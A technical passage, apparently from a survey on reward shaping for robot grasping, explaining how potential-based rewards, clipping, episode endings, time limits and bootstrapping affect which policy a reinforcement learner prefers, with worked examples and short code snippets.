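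They show how large the effect can be in a simulated 25 by 25 grid, using the optimal values, which are ideal guidance, as the potential. A learner with initial estimates of 0 soon found a good route, but with initial estimates of 1 or −1 it had not settled on one within 100,000 training steps.

Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every unfinished state. Adding c changes the reward of each ordinary step by −(1 − γ)c. The designer can therefore raise all these rewards by any chosen amount β by setting c = −β/(1 − γ). The recommended amount is

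β = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the task's usual reward per step. For a penalty of 0.01 per step, initial estimates of 0 and γ = 0.99, β is 0.01 and c is −1. Subtracting 1 from every unfinished state's potential cancels the time penalty on ordinary steps.

The finished state must keep its potential of 0, so the last step earns an extra 1. After discounting, the extra rewards add up to 1 however long the task takes, so the shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This fits Wiewiora's result on initial estimates, since adding a constant to the potential is equivalent to adding it to every initial estimate.

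In further grid experiments with a reward only at the goal, Müller and Kudenko tried three initial estimates and several shifts. Only the shift given by the formula led to the optimal route within 250,000 steps, although it changed the rewards by at most 0.05 per step.

The drawback appeared in a task with a reward of −1 per step. With γ = 0.95, cancelling that penalty requires a constant of about −20, which adds about 20 to the reward for reaching any ending. The code also treated running out of time as an ending, so while some learners found the goal quickly, others kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out. The shift is risky if a task can end in failure, because a learner that has seldom succeeded may find the failure first.

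They also tested neural networks on two standard control problems. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the learner receives a reward of -1 per step. Raising each reward by 1 worked best, as the formula predicts if the initial estimates are close to 0. In Cart Pole, the learner earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Performance stayed near zero when they raised this reward, but shaping with the reward unchanged or lowered led to faster learning than no shaping. Neither problem involves grasping, but a designer could try a few shifts on a robot with little extra code.

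Adding a constant to Φ cannot fix the shortcut of omitting γ, because the constant cancels out of Φ(next) − Φ(current) on every step except the last.

### Clipping and scaling

The reward cycle can return if the training code clips rewards, which means replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. It can also return if designers set negative shaping rewards to zero so that penalties don't discourage the robot from exploring.

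With a potential of 1 for holding the block, the penalties for holding and releasing it cancel the 0.99 reward for grasping it. If the code sets those penalties to zero, it in effect restores the entry bonus, because the robot can collect the 0.99 again every ten steps. Repeating this loop forever is then worth about 10.4, while finishing at once is worth about 6.5.

Clipping to a symmetric range such as −1 to 1 isn't safe either. The height potential is 1 for a block held at table height and 3 at 10 cm. The robot receives 0.99 for grasping the block and about 1.8 in total for raising it by 1 cm per step, and clipping changes none of these rewards. Dropping the block should give a penalty of 3, but clipping reduces it to 1, so the robot gains about 1.8 per round before discounting. If the code also clips the success reward, that reward falls from 10 to 1, which is barely more than the reward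 for a grasp.

Uniform scaling has no such effect. Jenner and colleagues note that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal. A loop whose rewards total zero still totals zero, and every other difference between policies scales by the same factor. Dividing all the rewards in this example by 10 would make the success reward 1 and the drop reward −0.3, so the code would no longer clip any of them.

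The designer can also scale the shaping reward alone, because a multiple of a potential is another potential. Scaling only the penalties is a mistake. If the designer halves them, the robot receives 0.99 for each grasp and loses only 0.5 for letting go, so it gains reward by repeating the cycle.

In a list of training settings, "clipping" can refer to things other than rewards. Nouri and colleagues clip the robot's observations and the size of each update to the network, and Miller and colleagues limit how far the policy can change at once. These settings may affect learning, but they don't change the reward cycle's total.

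Normalizing rewards by dividing them by a slowly changing estimate of their spread is close to uniform scaling, since the estimate hardly changes between a grasp and the next release. Subtracting their average is different because it adds the same amount to every step. Müller and Kudenko warn that adding a constant to all rewards, including the last, can change the optimal policy in a task that ends. If most steps carry a penalty of 0.01 and the average reward is also about −0.01, subtracting the average removes the penalty and part of the robot's incentive to finish.

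## Ending the episode on success or on a drop

Many environments end an episode as soon as the robot succeeds, and some also end it when the robot drops the object. Either ending cuts off all later rewards, which changes how much a grasp bonus is worth and how the code must handle a potential on the last step. Episodes that end only because time has run out need separate treatment.

### When success ends the episode

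A robot that earns an entry bonus for each grasp gives up all later bonuses when it finishes the task. In the running example without a time limit, those bonuses are worth about 9.5 after discounting, compared with 5.5 for success. Within about five steps of the target, finishing would be worth slightly more than regrasping, but a policy that regrasps from the start never carries the block that far.

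Per-step rewards cause a similar problem. In the GitHub discussion *Why is success not a criterion in the reward function?*, a user of Meta-World (a collection of 50 simulated manipulation tasks) argues that ending each episode at success would teach every agent to stay close to the goal without reaching it. This is correct if waiting near the goal earns more reward than finishing.

Gudimella and colleagues made the success bonus larger than all the reward the robot could earn by waiting, but such a bonus alone can still let the robot wait first and finish at the last moment. They dealt with this by multiplying both the bonus and the other rewards by

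1 − t/t_max

where t is the current step and t_max is the time limit, 50 steps for each skill.

Suppose the robot has m steps left, the full success bonus is B and the full reward for waiting is w per step. Waiting one more step earns w·m/50 and lowers the success bonus by B/50. Without discounting, finishing at once is therefore best if B is greater than m·w. At the start of an episode, when m is 50, this requires B to be more than 50 times w.

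A smaller bonus may not be enough, even if finishing at the first step earns more than waiting for the whole episode. With w = 1 and B = 26, those two choices earn 26 and 25.5, but the robot can earn 32 by waiting until 26 steps remain and then finishing. Gudimella and colleagues' trained system completed all 500 of its test episodes, but they did not test other bonus sizes.

### When the episode continues after success

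Some tasks require the robot to keep the object at the target. In the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, for example, a simulated Fetch robot has to hold the block there indefinitely. Habitat, a simulator for household robots, lets the designer choose whether success ends the episode. According to *CONFIG KEYS*, Habitat's list of settings, continuing after success is useful when the robot has to decide when to switch skills.

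If the robot receives a success reward at every step while the block is at the target, it no longer gives up future reward by finishing. The success reward must exceed roughly what the regrasp loop yields, which is b/k per step, or 0.1 in the running example. The exact threshold is 0.096 per step for a robot already at the target. It rises to 0.17 for a robot 60 steps away, because its first success reward comes later.

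These thresholds assume that the robot earns no success reward while it regrasps. If each loop interrupts the success reward for only five of its ten steps, the reward has to be above about 0.2. If the success test checks only the block's position, the robot can release and regrasp a block resting at the target without losing any success reward, so making that reward larger can't stop the loop.

If the robot earns the success reward of 10 only once and the episode continues, it can complete the task and then go back to regrasping the block. In the running example, this plan is worth 10.6, compared with 9.5 for regrasping from the start.

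### When a drop ends the episode

Ending the episode at every drop makes the regrasp loop impossible. A robot that lets go after its first grasp earns nothing more, whereas finishing is still worth 5.5. But the robot also never practises picking up a dropped object.

Training data can have the same gap. In the version of Habitat's pick task used in *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* (2024), dropping the object ends the episode in failure. The researchers trained a policy on the task and recorded 20,000 successful attempts, so none of these can include a recovery from a drop.

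In the pick task, a robot must pick up a household object and bring it to a resting position near its body. Designers have handled drops in several ways. In *Habitat 2.0* (2021), the grasp never slips, and the simulator blocks the release command once the robot holds the object. In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, objects can slide off, and the attempt fails once the held object is more than 9 cm from the end of the arm.

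The simulator's software library has its own defaults, listed in AI Habitat's *RearrangePickRewardMeasurementConfig class* for picking and in AI Habitat's *habitat.config.default_structured_configs.PlaceRewardMeasurementConfig class* for placing. The table compares these with the two published designs:

| Task | Main bonuses | Effect of a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Pick, 2021 | 5 for pickup, 20 for success | The robot cannot drop the object |
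| Pick, 2022 | 1 for pickup, 2.5 for success | Episode ends, penalty of 1 |
| Place, 2022 | 1 for release within 15 cm of the goal, 2.5 for success | Episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the release is farther away |
| Pick, library defaults | 2 for pickup | Episode ends, penalty of 0.5 |
| Place, library defaults | 5 for placing | Episode ends if the drop is in the wrong place, no penalty |

With the library's pick defaults, a robot that grasps the object and drops it keeps 1.5 of its reward, but it can do this only once per episode.

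A drop that ends the episode can also let the robot escape time penalties. In the running example, a time penalty of 0.1 per step cancels the undiscounted gain from regrasping. Carrying the block to the target then incurs 6 in penalties, against a success reward of 10. If the robot succeeds in less than 60% of its attempts, dropping the block at once gives a higher expected return. The 2022 place task avoids this because its time penalty is only 0.002 per step. Over the full 200 steps, that adds up to 0.4, less than the penalty of 1 for a bad drop.

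Strict conditions for ending an episode can slow learning too. Gudimella and colleagues ended the lifting episode if the object left a virtual cylinder around its starting position, to encourage a straight lift. One training run had not produced an effective policy after 7.5 million samples, and they attribute this to the narrow cylinder.

A sensible compromise is to end the episode only when the robot cannot recover. The *Task* documentation page for Isaac Lab Arena, software for building robot-training environments, gives an object falling off the table as an example of a failure. If the block falls onto the table instead, the robot can try again. The grasping task in BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household activities, ends only when time runs out.

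These second attempts also make the regrasp loop possible again, so the designer still needs a reward that the robot cannot collect repeatedly. If every drop has to end the episode, the designer could start some episodes with the block where earlier drops left it, so that the robot practices picking it up.

### How an ending changes the shaped return

Giving the grasp and lift bonuses as a difference in potential stops the robot from collecting them repeatedly, without ending the episode at every drop. But when an episode does end, the potential of its last state can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017) showed why in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* by adding up the shaping rewards.

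Consider an episode of three steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting to the start, the shaping rewards are:

| Step | Discounted shaping reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 2 | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 3 | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The same cancellation works for any number of steps N:

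shaped return = original return + γ^N·Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The potential of the first state is the same for every policy that starts there, so shaping can change which policy is best only through the final term. That term depends on the robot's actions because they determine where and when the episode ends.

Grześ gives an example with two goals, each one step away from a state whose potential is 0:

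| | Wrong goal | Right goal |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 100 |
| Potential | 1000 | 10 |
| Shaped reward | 1000γ | 100 + 10γ |

The wrong goal has the higher shaped reward if 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, that is, if γ > 10/99, or about 0.101. Almost all discount factors used in robotics are well above that. With γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is 990 for the wrong goal and 109.9 for the right one.

Robots have similar choices when an episode can end in several ways. In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, for example, the drawer-opening task ends in failure if the robot leaves an area of 2 by 3 metres. Suppose a robot is holding a lifted block with a potential of 3, five steps from such a boundary and 60 steps from success. The code sets the potential to 0 when the task is finished but leaves it at 3 when the robot crosses the boundary. Before subtracting the starting potential,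 which is the same in both cases, crossing is worth about 2.9 and certain success about 5.5. If the robot would succeed less than 52% of the time by continuing the task, and otherwise end with a potential of 0, it earns more by leaving the area with the block.

The final potential can also disrupt cooperation between two learners. Grześ describes a two-move game that ends with a reward of 10, 9 or −10. Without shaping, no stable pair of policies leads to −10, because the first player could do better by changing its opening move. With a large enough potential on that ending, a pair of policies that leads to it becomes stable, because neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

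### Setting the final potential to zero

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 in the state where an episode ends. The shaped return is then the original return minus Φ(first state), so shaping no longer affects the choice between endings. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Setting the final potential to 0 subtracts all at once what the robot would lose if the episode never ended and it stayed in its final state. With a potential of 3 and γ of 0.99, it would lose 0.03 at every step, and those losses would add up to 3 after discounting. If the episode ends without this correction, the robot avoids the losses and keeps the potential.

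On the last step, the shaping reward is therefore −Φ(current state), even if the robot succeeds. With a success reward of R, the robot receives R − Φ on that step. If R is 1 and the potential Φ is 3, the robot receives −2 for succeeding. Holding the block forever would give it −3 in total, so success is still better by exactly 1, the original reward.

The earlier potentials based on expected success show what happens on a drop. They were 3.68 for a free block and 5.18 for a lifted one. For a robot that has lifted the block, the possible rewards on the next step are:

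| Event | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success ends the episode | 10 | −5.18 | 4.82 |
| A drop ends the episode | 0 | −5.18 | −5.18 |
| The robot drops the block and the episode continues | 0 | −1.54 | −1.54 |

The reward for success is 10 higher than for a drop that ends the episode, as it would be without shaping. If the episode continues after the drop, the penalty is smaller because the robot still has a chance to regrasp the block. The difference of 3.64 between the two penalties is the discounted potential of the free block.

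Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, so that success does not look like a penalty, does not solve the problem, as Grześ found after suggesting it in earlier work. The sum of shaping rewards then stops one state earlier, and the robot keeps the potential of the state just before the ending.

Omitting the last shaping reward can change which method is best. In the earlier choice between pushing a block to its target and carrying it there, pushing was worth 5.47 and carrying 4.95. If the potential is 0 throughout the push and 3 for a lifted block, the omission adds about 1.5 to the value of carrying, making it the better method at 6.4.

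The same omission makes dropping the block too attractive. A robot with a lifted block would lose nothing by dropping it at once and ending the episode. Holding the block on the way to the target would incur 1.34 in shaping penalties for a chance at a success reward worth 5.47. A robot that succeeds less than about 25% of the time would do better by dropping the block. With the correct last step, the robot gains by trying even if its chance of success is small.

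Giving every ending the same nonzero potential is safe only without discounting. Grześ shows that with γ = 1, a potential of C at every ending adds C to the return of every policy that eventually ends. With γ below 1, the potential adds more when the episode ends sooner. If C is 10 and γ is 0.99, a robot 60 steps from the target gets a higher return by ending the episode immediately with a drop, unless its chance of success is above about 80%.

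The correct calculation takes only a few lines of code:

```
next_phi = 0 if terminated else potential(next_state)
shaping = gamma * next_phi - phi
phi = next_phi
```

Here `terminated` is true after success or a drop that ends the task. At the start of each episode, the program must set `phi` to the potential of the first state. Two short scripts that start from the same state, one that succeeds and one that drops the block, can check the result. In each, the discounted shaping rewards should sum to −Φ(first state).

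### Good and bad endings

A zero final potential gives success and failure the same potential, which *Reward Machines* describes as a drawback. In its coffee-delivery example, the agent earns 1 for bringing coffee to an office, and breaking a decoration ends the episode without a task reward. The potential is minus the estimated value of each stage. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is −0.9 before the agent has the coffee and −1 afterwards. Every ending has a potential of 0, so the agent receives a positive shaping reward for breaking a decoration.

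Most of the awkwardness comes from the minus sign. The table shows the total reward for each ending with the paper's potential and with the estimated value itself:

| Ending | Φ = −value | Φ = value |
|---|---|---|
| Break a decoration before getting the coffee | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Break a decoration after getting the coffee | 1 | −1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 2 | 0 |

In both columns, once the agent has the coffee, delivering it earns 1 more than breaking a decoration, so the best policy is the same. But a learner that has not yet discovered the office is rewarded for breaking a decoration in the first column and penalized for it in the second. For a robot arm, a positive potential for holding the object similarly penalizes a drop that ends the episode, starting from the first attempt.

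The paper's experiments do not isolate this problem. In the grid worlds, shaping helped ordinary Q-learning. Those learners started with an estimate of 2 for every action, so a reward of 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration would have fallen below that estimate, and they would probably have tried something else. In a continuous environment with moving coloured balls, shaping lowered the performance of every method when agents learned several tasks together. Some of those tasks ended in failure when the agent touched the wrong ball, but the paper did not test whether the rewards for bad endings caused the decline.

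Giving a bad ending a lower potential than success would bring back the problem in Grześ's two-goal example. If a drop had a potential of −5 and success had 0, the robot would in effect receive a penalty of about 5 for ending the episode with a drop. A designer who wants that penalty should put it in the task reward, where it is clear that the penalty may change the best policy, for example by favouring a slower but more secure grip.

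## Ending the episode at a time limit

Training episodes usually have a time limit, as in the running example. The limit caps how many times the robot can collect a repeated bonus, but it also adds another kind of last step, which the reward code and the learner have to handle consistently.

### Repeated bonuses under a time limit

With an entry bonus, the time limit caps the number of regrasps at 20, but the first regrasp still increases the total reward. Even with only 70 steps left after the first grasp, the robot can regrasp once, succeed at step 70 and earn 6.9 instead of 6.5.

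The incentive disappears only if fewer than 70 steps remain, but then a robot that drops the block by accident also has no time to try again. The designer can't set this margin precisely because the limit runs from the start of the episode, so a robot that learns to reach the block sooner gains time to regrasp it.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that a time limit gives little protection. They trained agents to cross a small grid through a single gap in a line of wall or lava, with at most 324 steps per episode. One reward gave a bonus for every move towards the goal and no penalty for moves away, like the upward-movement reward for a block. Agents failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs with this reward, and went round in loops in almost every test episode. An episode that ran out of time earned 11.0 to 11.5 in shaping reward,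 while reaching the goal earned at most 1. With exact potential-based shaping from the same distances to the goal, agents reached the goal in 97% of final tests on the wall task and 61% on the lava task.

If the robot receives a stage reward at every step, a longer time limit makes hovering more valuable. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such rewards can favour longer episodes.

### Holding the block when time runs out

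Rewarding the grasp through a potential difference stops the robot from gaining extra reward by regrasping, but Grześ's equation leaves a final term, γ^N·Φ(last state), after N steps. If the code uses the ordinary potential at the time limit, a robot that grasps the block and holds it for 200 steps keeps 0.134 of its grasp reward when γ = 0.99, and the full reward when there is no discounting.

Either amount is small compared with the reward for finishing, but the payment can still change the best policy when success is uncertain and little time remains. Suppose the robot holds a lifted block, with a potential of 3, and has 60 steps left, just enough to finish. If it tries and fails, the block will be on the table, with a potential of 0. At the time limit, holding the block earns 3 and success earns 10, so the robot should keep holding unless its chance of success is above 30%. In the original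 task, it should try to finish if it has any chance of success.

The leftover reward is larger in short episodes. With γ = 0.99, the robot keeps 61% of the final potential after 50 steps and 13% after 200. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential at their 324-step limit, which leaves about 4% of it in returns counted from the start of the episode, but 90% in returns counted from ten steps before the end.

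### When the limit is part of the task

Some tasks have a real deadline. For example, a packing robot may have 20 seconds before the conveyor belt moves on, and nothing it does later counts. For these tasks, the designer should set the potential to 0 at the limit, and the learner should treat all reward after the limit as 0. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(first state) for every policy, as they do after success or a final drop.

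The policy also has to observe how much time remains. A held block is worth about 5.5 with 100 steps left but nothing with 50, because the robot can't finish in time. Without a clock in its input, the learner treats these situations as the same state and learns something like an average of their values. The shaping reward has the same problem, because a held block now has a potential of 1 before the deadline and 0 at it. Bahrpeyma's rule for scheduled potentials therefore also requires the state to include the time.

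A clock does not repair an entry bonus, because it also helps the robot to keep regrasping and still finish just in time.

### When the limit is only for training

Most time limits in robot training are there to reset the robot to a new starting position so that it encounters more varied situations. Ending an episode this way, when the task could have continued, is called truncation. The learner should then estimate the reward it would have received after the cut-off, usually by bootstrapping, which means using its own value estimate for the last state.

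For such a limit, the designer should keep the true potential of the last state and bootstrap from that state. To see why this works, let G be the discounted task reward collected in N steps, and let V(s) be the value of state s in the original task under the policy the learner is evaluating. In the shaped task, the same state has the value V(s) − Φ(s). The parts of the estimated return are:

| Part | Discounted amount |
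|---|---|
| Task rewards before the limit | G |
| Shaping rewards before the limit | γ^N·Φ(last) − Φ(first) |
| Estimated value after the limit | γ^N·V(last) − γ^N·Φ(last) |
| Total | G + γ^N·V(last) − Φ(first) |

The potential of the last state cancels, so the total is the return of the unshaped task, including rewards after the cut-off, minus a constant that is the same for every policy. The robot gains nothing by holding the block at the cut-off, because the value estimate for a held block is lower by exactly the potential the robot kept.

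This policy doesn't need to observe the time, because the task doesn't change at the time limit. But the learner would treat a loop with an entry bonus as endless. Accurate bootstrapping therefore removes even the cap on the number of bonuses, and in the running example it raises the estimated return for regrasping throughout the episode from 9.2 to 10.5.

### Correcting the last step twice

Zeroing the potential and bootstrapping are each correct in their own setting, but a learner that does both subtracts the last potential twice. Let r be the task reward on the last step, from state s to the last state s′. With the potential set to 0, the shaping reward is −Φ(s). Bootstrapping then adds γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)], which gives

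r − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − γΦ(s′)

The correct target is r − Φ(s) + γV(s′), so the error is −γΦ(s′). The opposite mistake is to keep the potential and not bootstrap, which causes the payment for holding at the cut-off. There are four combinations:

| | Learner does not bootstrap | Learner bootstraps |
|---|---|---|
| Last potential set to 0 | Correct for a real deadline | Too low by γΦ(last) |
| Last potential kept | Too high by γΦ(last) | Correct for a training limit |

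In the running example, correcting twice subtracts 0.99 from the robot's reward whenever the time limit arrives while it is holding the block. If the policy's input doesn't include the time, the learner spreads this penalty over all the steps spent holding. If the limit arrives on one in every 200 of those steps, the average penalty is about 0.005 per step. For a robot that has learned to grasp but not to finish, this lowers the estimated value of holding the block forever by about 0.5. The robot may then learn to avoid grasping.

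When the potential is negative, the error adds reward. If the last state has a potential of −2 because the block is far from its target, the learner wrongly adds a reward of 1.98.

### The 2017 experiments on time limits

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes and tests the two treatments of the value estimate. It found that researchers had largely overlooked the issue, even when designing popular benchmarks. Its experiments used no potential-based shaping, so they support the rules about clocks and bootstrapping but not the handling of Φ.

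One experiment used a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move cost 1, staying still was free, and an episode lasted at most three steps. The researchers trained three versions of the same Q-learner:

| Version | What it learned |
|---|---|
| No clock, every cut-off treated as a real ending | Go to the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it |
| Clock in the input | Go to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay still |
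| No clock, bootstrapping at cut-offs | Go to the more valuable goal, however far away |

The second and third policies are both right, but for different tasks, because one maximizes reward within three steps and the other over an unlimited period.

Pardo and colleagues then tested the clock on 19 standard control tasks with PPO, a common algorithm for training neural-network policies. Adding the remaining time to the input made learning better and more stable. The benefit was clearest when rewards were not discounted, a setting in which the version without a clock often failed badly. On some tasks the two versions performed equally well at first, but the one without a clock fell behind later because a policy that gets better at staying upright reaches the time limit more often.

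Giving the policy a clock can also accidentally make a time limit meant only for training part of the task. In 300-step episodes, a simulated one-legged robot with a clock learned to throw itself forwards just before time ran out, which increased the distance it covered but would have made it fall if the episode had continued. With bootstrapping instead of a clock, the same kind of robot trained on 200-step episodes and learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

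Their task closest to manipulation had a ball pushing a cube to a target. Each success earned a reward of 1 and moved the target, so the task never ended. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The version that bootstrapped reached far more targets per test episode than the standard one. This comparison suits a robot that must keep working past its training time limit, although the cube task had no grasping and no stage bonuses.

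An earlier study by other researchers found that a grid-world learner did much worse with a larger replay buffer of stored experience. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result over 30 runs with a 200-step limit. When they bootstrapped at the limit, learning was much faster and the size of the buffer hardly mattered. They explain that a learner reaches the limit in different places as its behaviour changes, so old cut-offs recorded as real endings become misleading.

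Bootstrapping is weak where the learner's estimates beyond the time limit are poor. If episodes always start in the same position and end early, the learner may never visit the later states. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states. For the grasping robot, this means starting some episodes with the block already in the gripper or partway to the target.

### How training libraries report the limit

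Older training code often used a single `done` flag for every kind of ending, which made this mistake easy to make. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on the successor to OpenAI's widely used Gym interface, separates termination, which depends on the state reached, from truncation at an arbitrary cut-off. In its *Gym Migration Guide*, the Farama Foundation tells users to replace `done` with two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, and to stop bootstrapping only after `terminated`. According to its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the change was mainly meant to encourage accurate implementations, since much tutorial code had got this wrong.

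Newer libraries follow the same scheme. *Jaxnasium* (2026) returns both flags and notes that Gymnax, another library of training environments, has done so since version 1.0. *rl-triton* (2026), which speeds up the calculation of learning targets on graphics processors, uses a value of zero after termination and a supplied estimate after truncation. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it is standard practice for learners that reuse old data to bootstrap at time limits but not at true endings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks the distinction as the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

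Having one flag for truncation and another for real endings does not guarantee correct shaping, because the designer usually writes the potential code separately. Müller and Kudenko advise setting the potential to 0 in both cases. This is correct when the time limit is a real deadline. But a program that also bootstraps after every truncation, as the migration guide recommends, corrects the last step twice.

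A single variable can keep the two decisions together:

```
ends = terminated or (truncated and limit_in_task)
next_phi = 0 if ends else potential(next_state)
next_value = 0 if ends else value(next_state)
shaping = gamma * next_phi - phi
target = reward + shaping + gamma * next_value
```

`limit_in_task` is true when the time limit is a real deadline, in which case the state must include the remaining time. The function `value` returns the learner's value estimate in the shaped task.

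The variable `next_state` must be the last state of the finished episode. Many programs reset the environment automatically and return the first state of the next episode instead, so *Jaxnasium* stores the final observation separately. If the code uses the reset state, the robot seems to lose the block at the time limit and return to the start. It then receives the full penalty for letting go, and the learner bootstraps from the wrong state.

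For the earlier script that holds the block until the time limit, the discounted shaping reward should be 0 if the limit is a deadline and 0.134 if it is a training limit. The designer can't tell from the script whether the learner bootstraps, so they should also print the learning target for one truncated step.

### The case against zeroing the last potential

Some researchers deliberately keep the potential at the cut-off, even where this changes the best policy. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, consider tasks with a reward only at the goal. If the last potential is 0, every failed episode from a given start has the same return, −Φ(first state), whether the robot carried the block almost to its target or never touched it. The learner therefore can't use these returns to distinguish which attempts came closer.

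This objection is strongest for methods that learn from whole episodes. A Q-learner receives a reward at each step, and those rewards still distinguish moves towards the goal from moves away from it. The potential is still useful as an initial guess, but the learner no longer permanently prefers failed episodes that ended in promising states.

Cipollone and colleagues keep that preference and repair the resulting bias with a second learner:

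1. They first solve a simplified version of the task, such as a map with one state per room, and use its optimal values as the potential.
2. One learner trains on the shaped reward, with the last potential kept, and chooses the actions.
3. A second learner trains on the same experience with only the task reward, and supplies the final policy.

The second learner provably converges to the optimal policy if its algorithm can learn from another policy's actions and the first learner keeps trying every action. This holds even if the first learner is biased.

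One experiment compared keeping the last potential with setting it to zero, using a grid of eight rooms, a 70-step limit and ten runs for each treatment. The agent learned noticeably faster when the potential was kept. Early in training, its returns varied with how close it had come to the goal, while the returns with a zeroed potential did not. If the learners bootstrapped at the limit, the zeroed version also contained the double correction, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

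The method must update two learners at every step. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the second learner is unnecessary in tasks with a single goal. They prove that if the potential is highest at the goal, keeping the last potential preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit.

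The grasping examples so far don't meet that assumption, because they give a finished task a potential of 0. Raising the goal's potential to 3 would satisfy it, but would not remove the incentive to hold the block. In the earlier choice with 60 steps left, success would now bring 13 and holding would still bring 3, so the robot should hold the block if its chance of success is below 23%. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to comparisons between policies that reach the goal in time.

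For other tasks, Canonaco and colleagues calculate how long the limit H must be for the best policy to stay the same:

H > log_γ [ (V₁ − V₂) / (Φmax + Rmax/(1 − γ)) ]

V₁ and V₂ are the values of the best and second-best policies, Φmax is the highest potential and Rmax is the largest reward for one step. In the running example, the second-best policy might finish one step later than the best, which lowers its value by 0.055. With a highest potential of 1, the formula requires about 980 steps, nearly five times the 200 available. Fewer steps are actually needed, because the formula allows for a reward of 10 at every step after the limit, but the robot can succeed only once.

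In the same eight-room grid, a single learner that kept the last potential did better than the two-learner method. The agent there could always turn back and try another route. The result may not hold for a robot that can knock its block out of reach, because that robot has more reason to stop at a safe, high-reward stage.

Canonaco and colleagues also trained agents on three Atari games, with ten runs for each method. Shaping sped up learning in all three. In Q\*bert, an agent with a simple network needed about a quarter as much play to match one that learned from images, and in Venture it did much better than the alternatives. These results provide little evidence about the effect of the last potential, because the Q\*bert and Venture rewards departed from the exact formula in other ways. In Q\*bert, for example, a correct move that should have earned 0 earned 0.1.

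Keeping the potential and bootstrapping at the time limit may provide most of the same early guidance without a permanent bias or a second learner. If the learner's estimates start at 0, bootstrapping initially adds nothing at the limit, so a robot that ends an episode holding the block keeps the potential for holding it, as in the method of Cipollone and colleagues. As the estimates approach V − Φ, they cancel this bonus, so the potential acts on the last step like the initial guess that Wiewiora described.

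None of these studies compares that combination with a zeroed potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar come closest. They keep the potential at the time limit and show that shaping leaves the learner's errors unchanged if bootstrapping is correct, rewards are unscaled, and the learner's value estimates are lower by Φ. Their training code rescaled rewards, so this held only approximately in their experiments. On the lava task, a potential based on the shortest safe path raised final success from 76% without shaping to 93%.

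On the easier wall task, with a smaller field of view, the agent never learned the task in 3 of 10 runs with the same potential and moved in loops until time ran out. Episodes that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones, about 2.6 versus 2.1, because the negative potential gave a small reward for every step of waiting. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that waiting was penalized instead, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause is unknown.

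## One-time bonuses, record-height rewards and drop penalties

Exact shaping requires a potential, the learner's discount factor and careful treatment of the last step. Designers often use simpler rules, such as giving a bonus only once, rewarding only new progress, or penalizing drops or elapsed time. These rules can stop the robot from earning extra reward by dropping and regrasping a block, but they may still change the best way to do the task.

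### One-time bonuses

Under a one-time bonus, the robot earns b for its first grasp in an episode and nothing for later ones. In the running example, finishing at once is still worth 6.5. The value of regrasping for the rest of the episode falls from 9.2 to 1, and the value of regrasping until step 140 and then finishing falls from 9.5 to 2.3.

A one-time bonus can still favour a grasp that the task doesn't need, as when it made carrying a block look better than pushing it. But a bonus of size b adds between 0 and b to the return of any policy, so the policy with the highest total return has a task return at most b below the best possible. With one-time bonuses for both grasping and lifting, the maximum shortfall is the sum of the two bonuses.

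The policy's input must show whether the robot has already earned the bonus. Otherwise a free block looks the same before the first grasp and after a drop, and the learner estimates an average bonus for grasping it. If 80% of the grasps in its recent experience are first grasps, that average is 0.8. This is above the break-even bonus of 0.58, so the learner may drop the block to try to earn a second bonus, which it won't receive. As regrasps become more common, the average falls and the learner should gradually stop dropping the block, but the drops waste training time.

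The code needs one extra variable:

```
bonus = b if holding and not earned else 0
earned = earned or holding
```

The program should reset `earned` only at the start of an episode. The furnace bug in MineRL shows the danger of checking only what the player holds now.

*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) used a one-time lifting bonus to train simulated arms with four-fingered hands. The tasks included holding an object at a target, throwing it into a container and turning it to match a series of poses. Until the object is 15 cm above the table, the policy earns 20 times the object's height at every step. When the object passes 15 cm, the policy earns a single bonus of 300, and a reward for moving the object closer to the target replaces the height reward. Reaching the target earns 1,000. The policy's input includes a flag for whether the object has passed 15 cm.

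The bonus has to be fairly large here because the hand loses a per-step reward when it lifts the object past the 15 cm threshold. If heights are in metres, holding the object just below 15 cm earns almost 3 per step. With γ = 0.99, doing this forever would give a discounted return of almost 300, about the same as the bonus. Crossing the threshold is still better because it also gives access to the target rewards, but with a much smaller bonus, a policy that had not yet learned to reach the target could have learned to hover just below the threshold.

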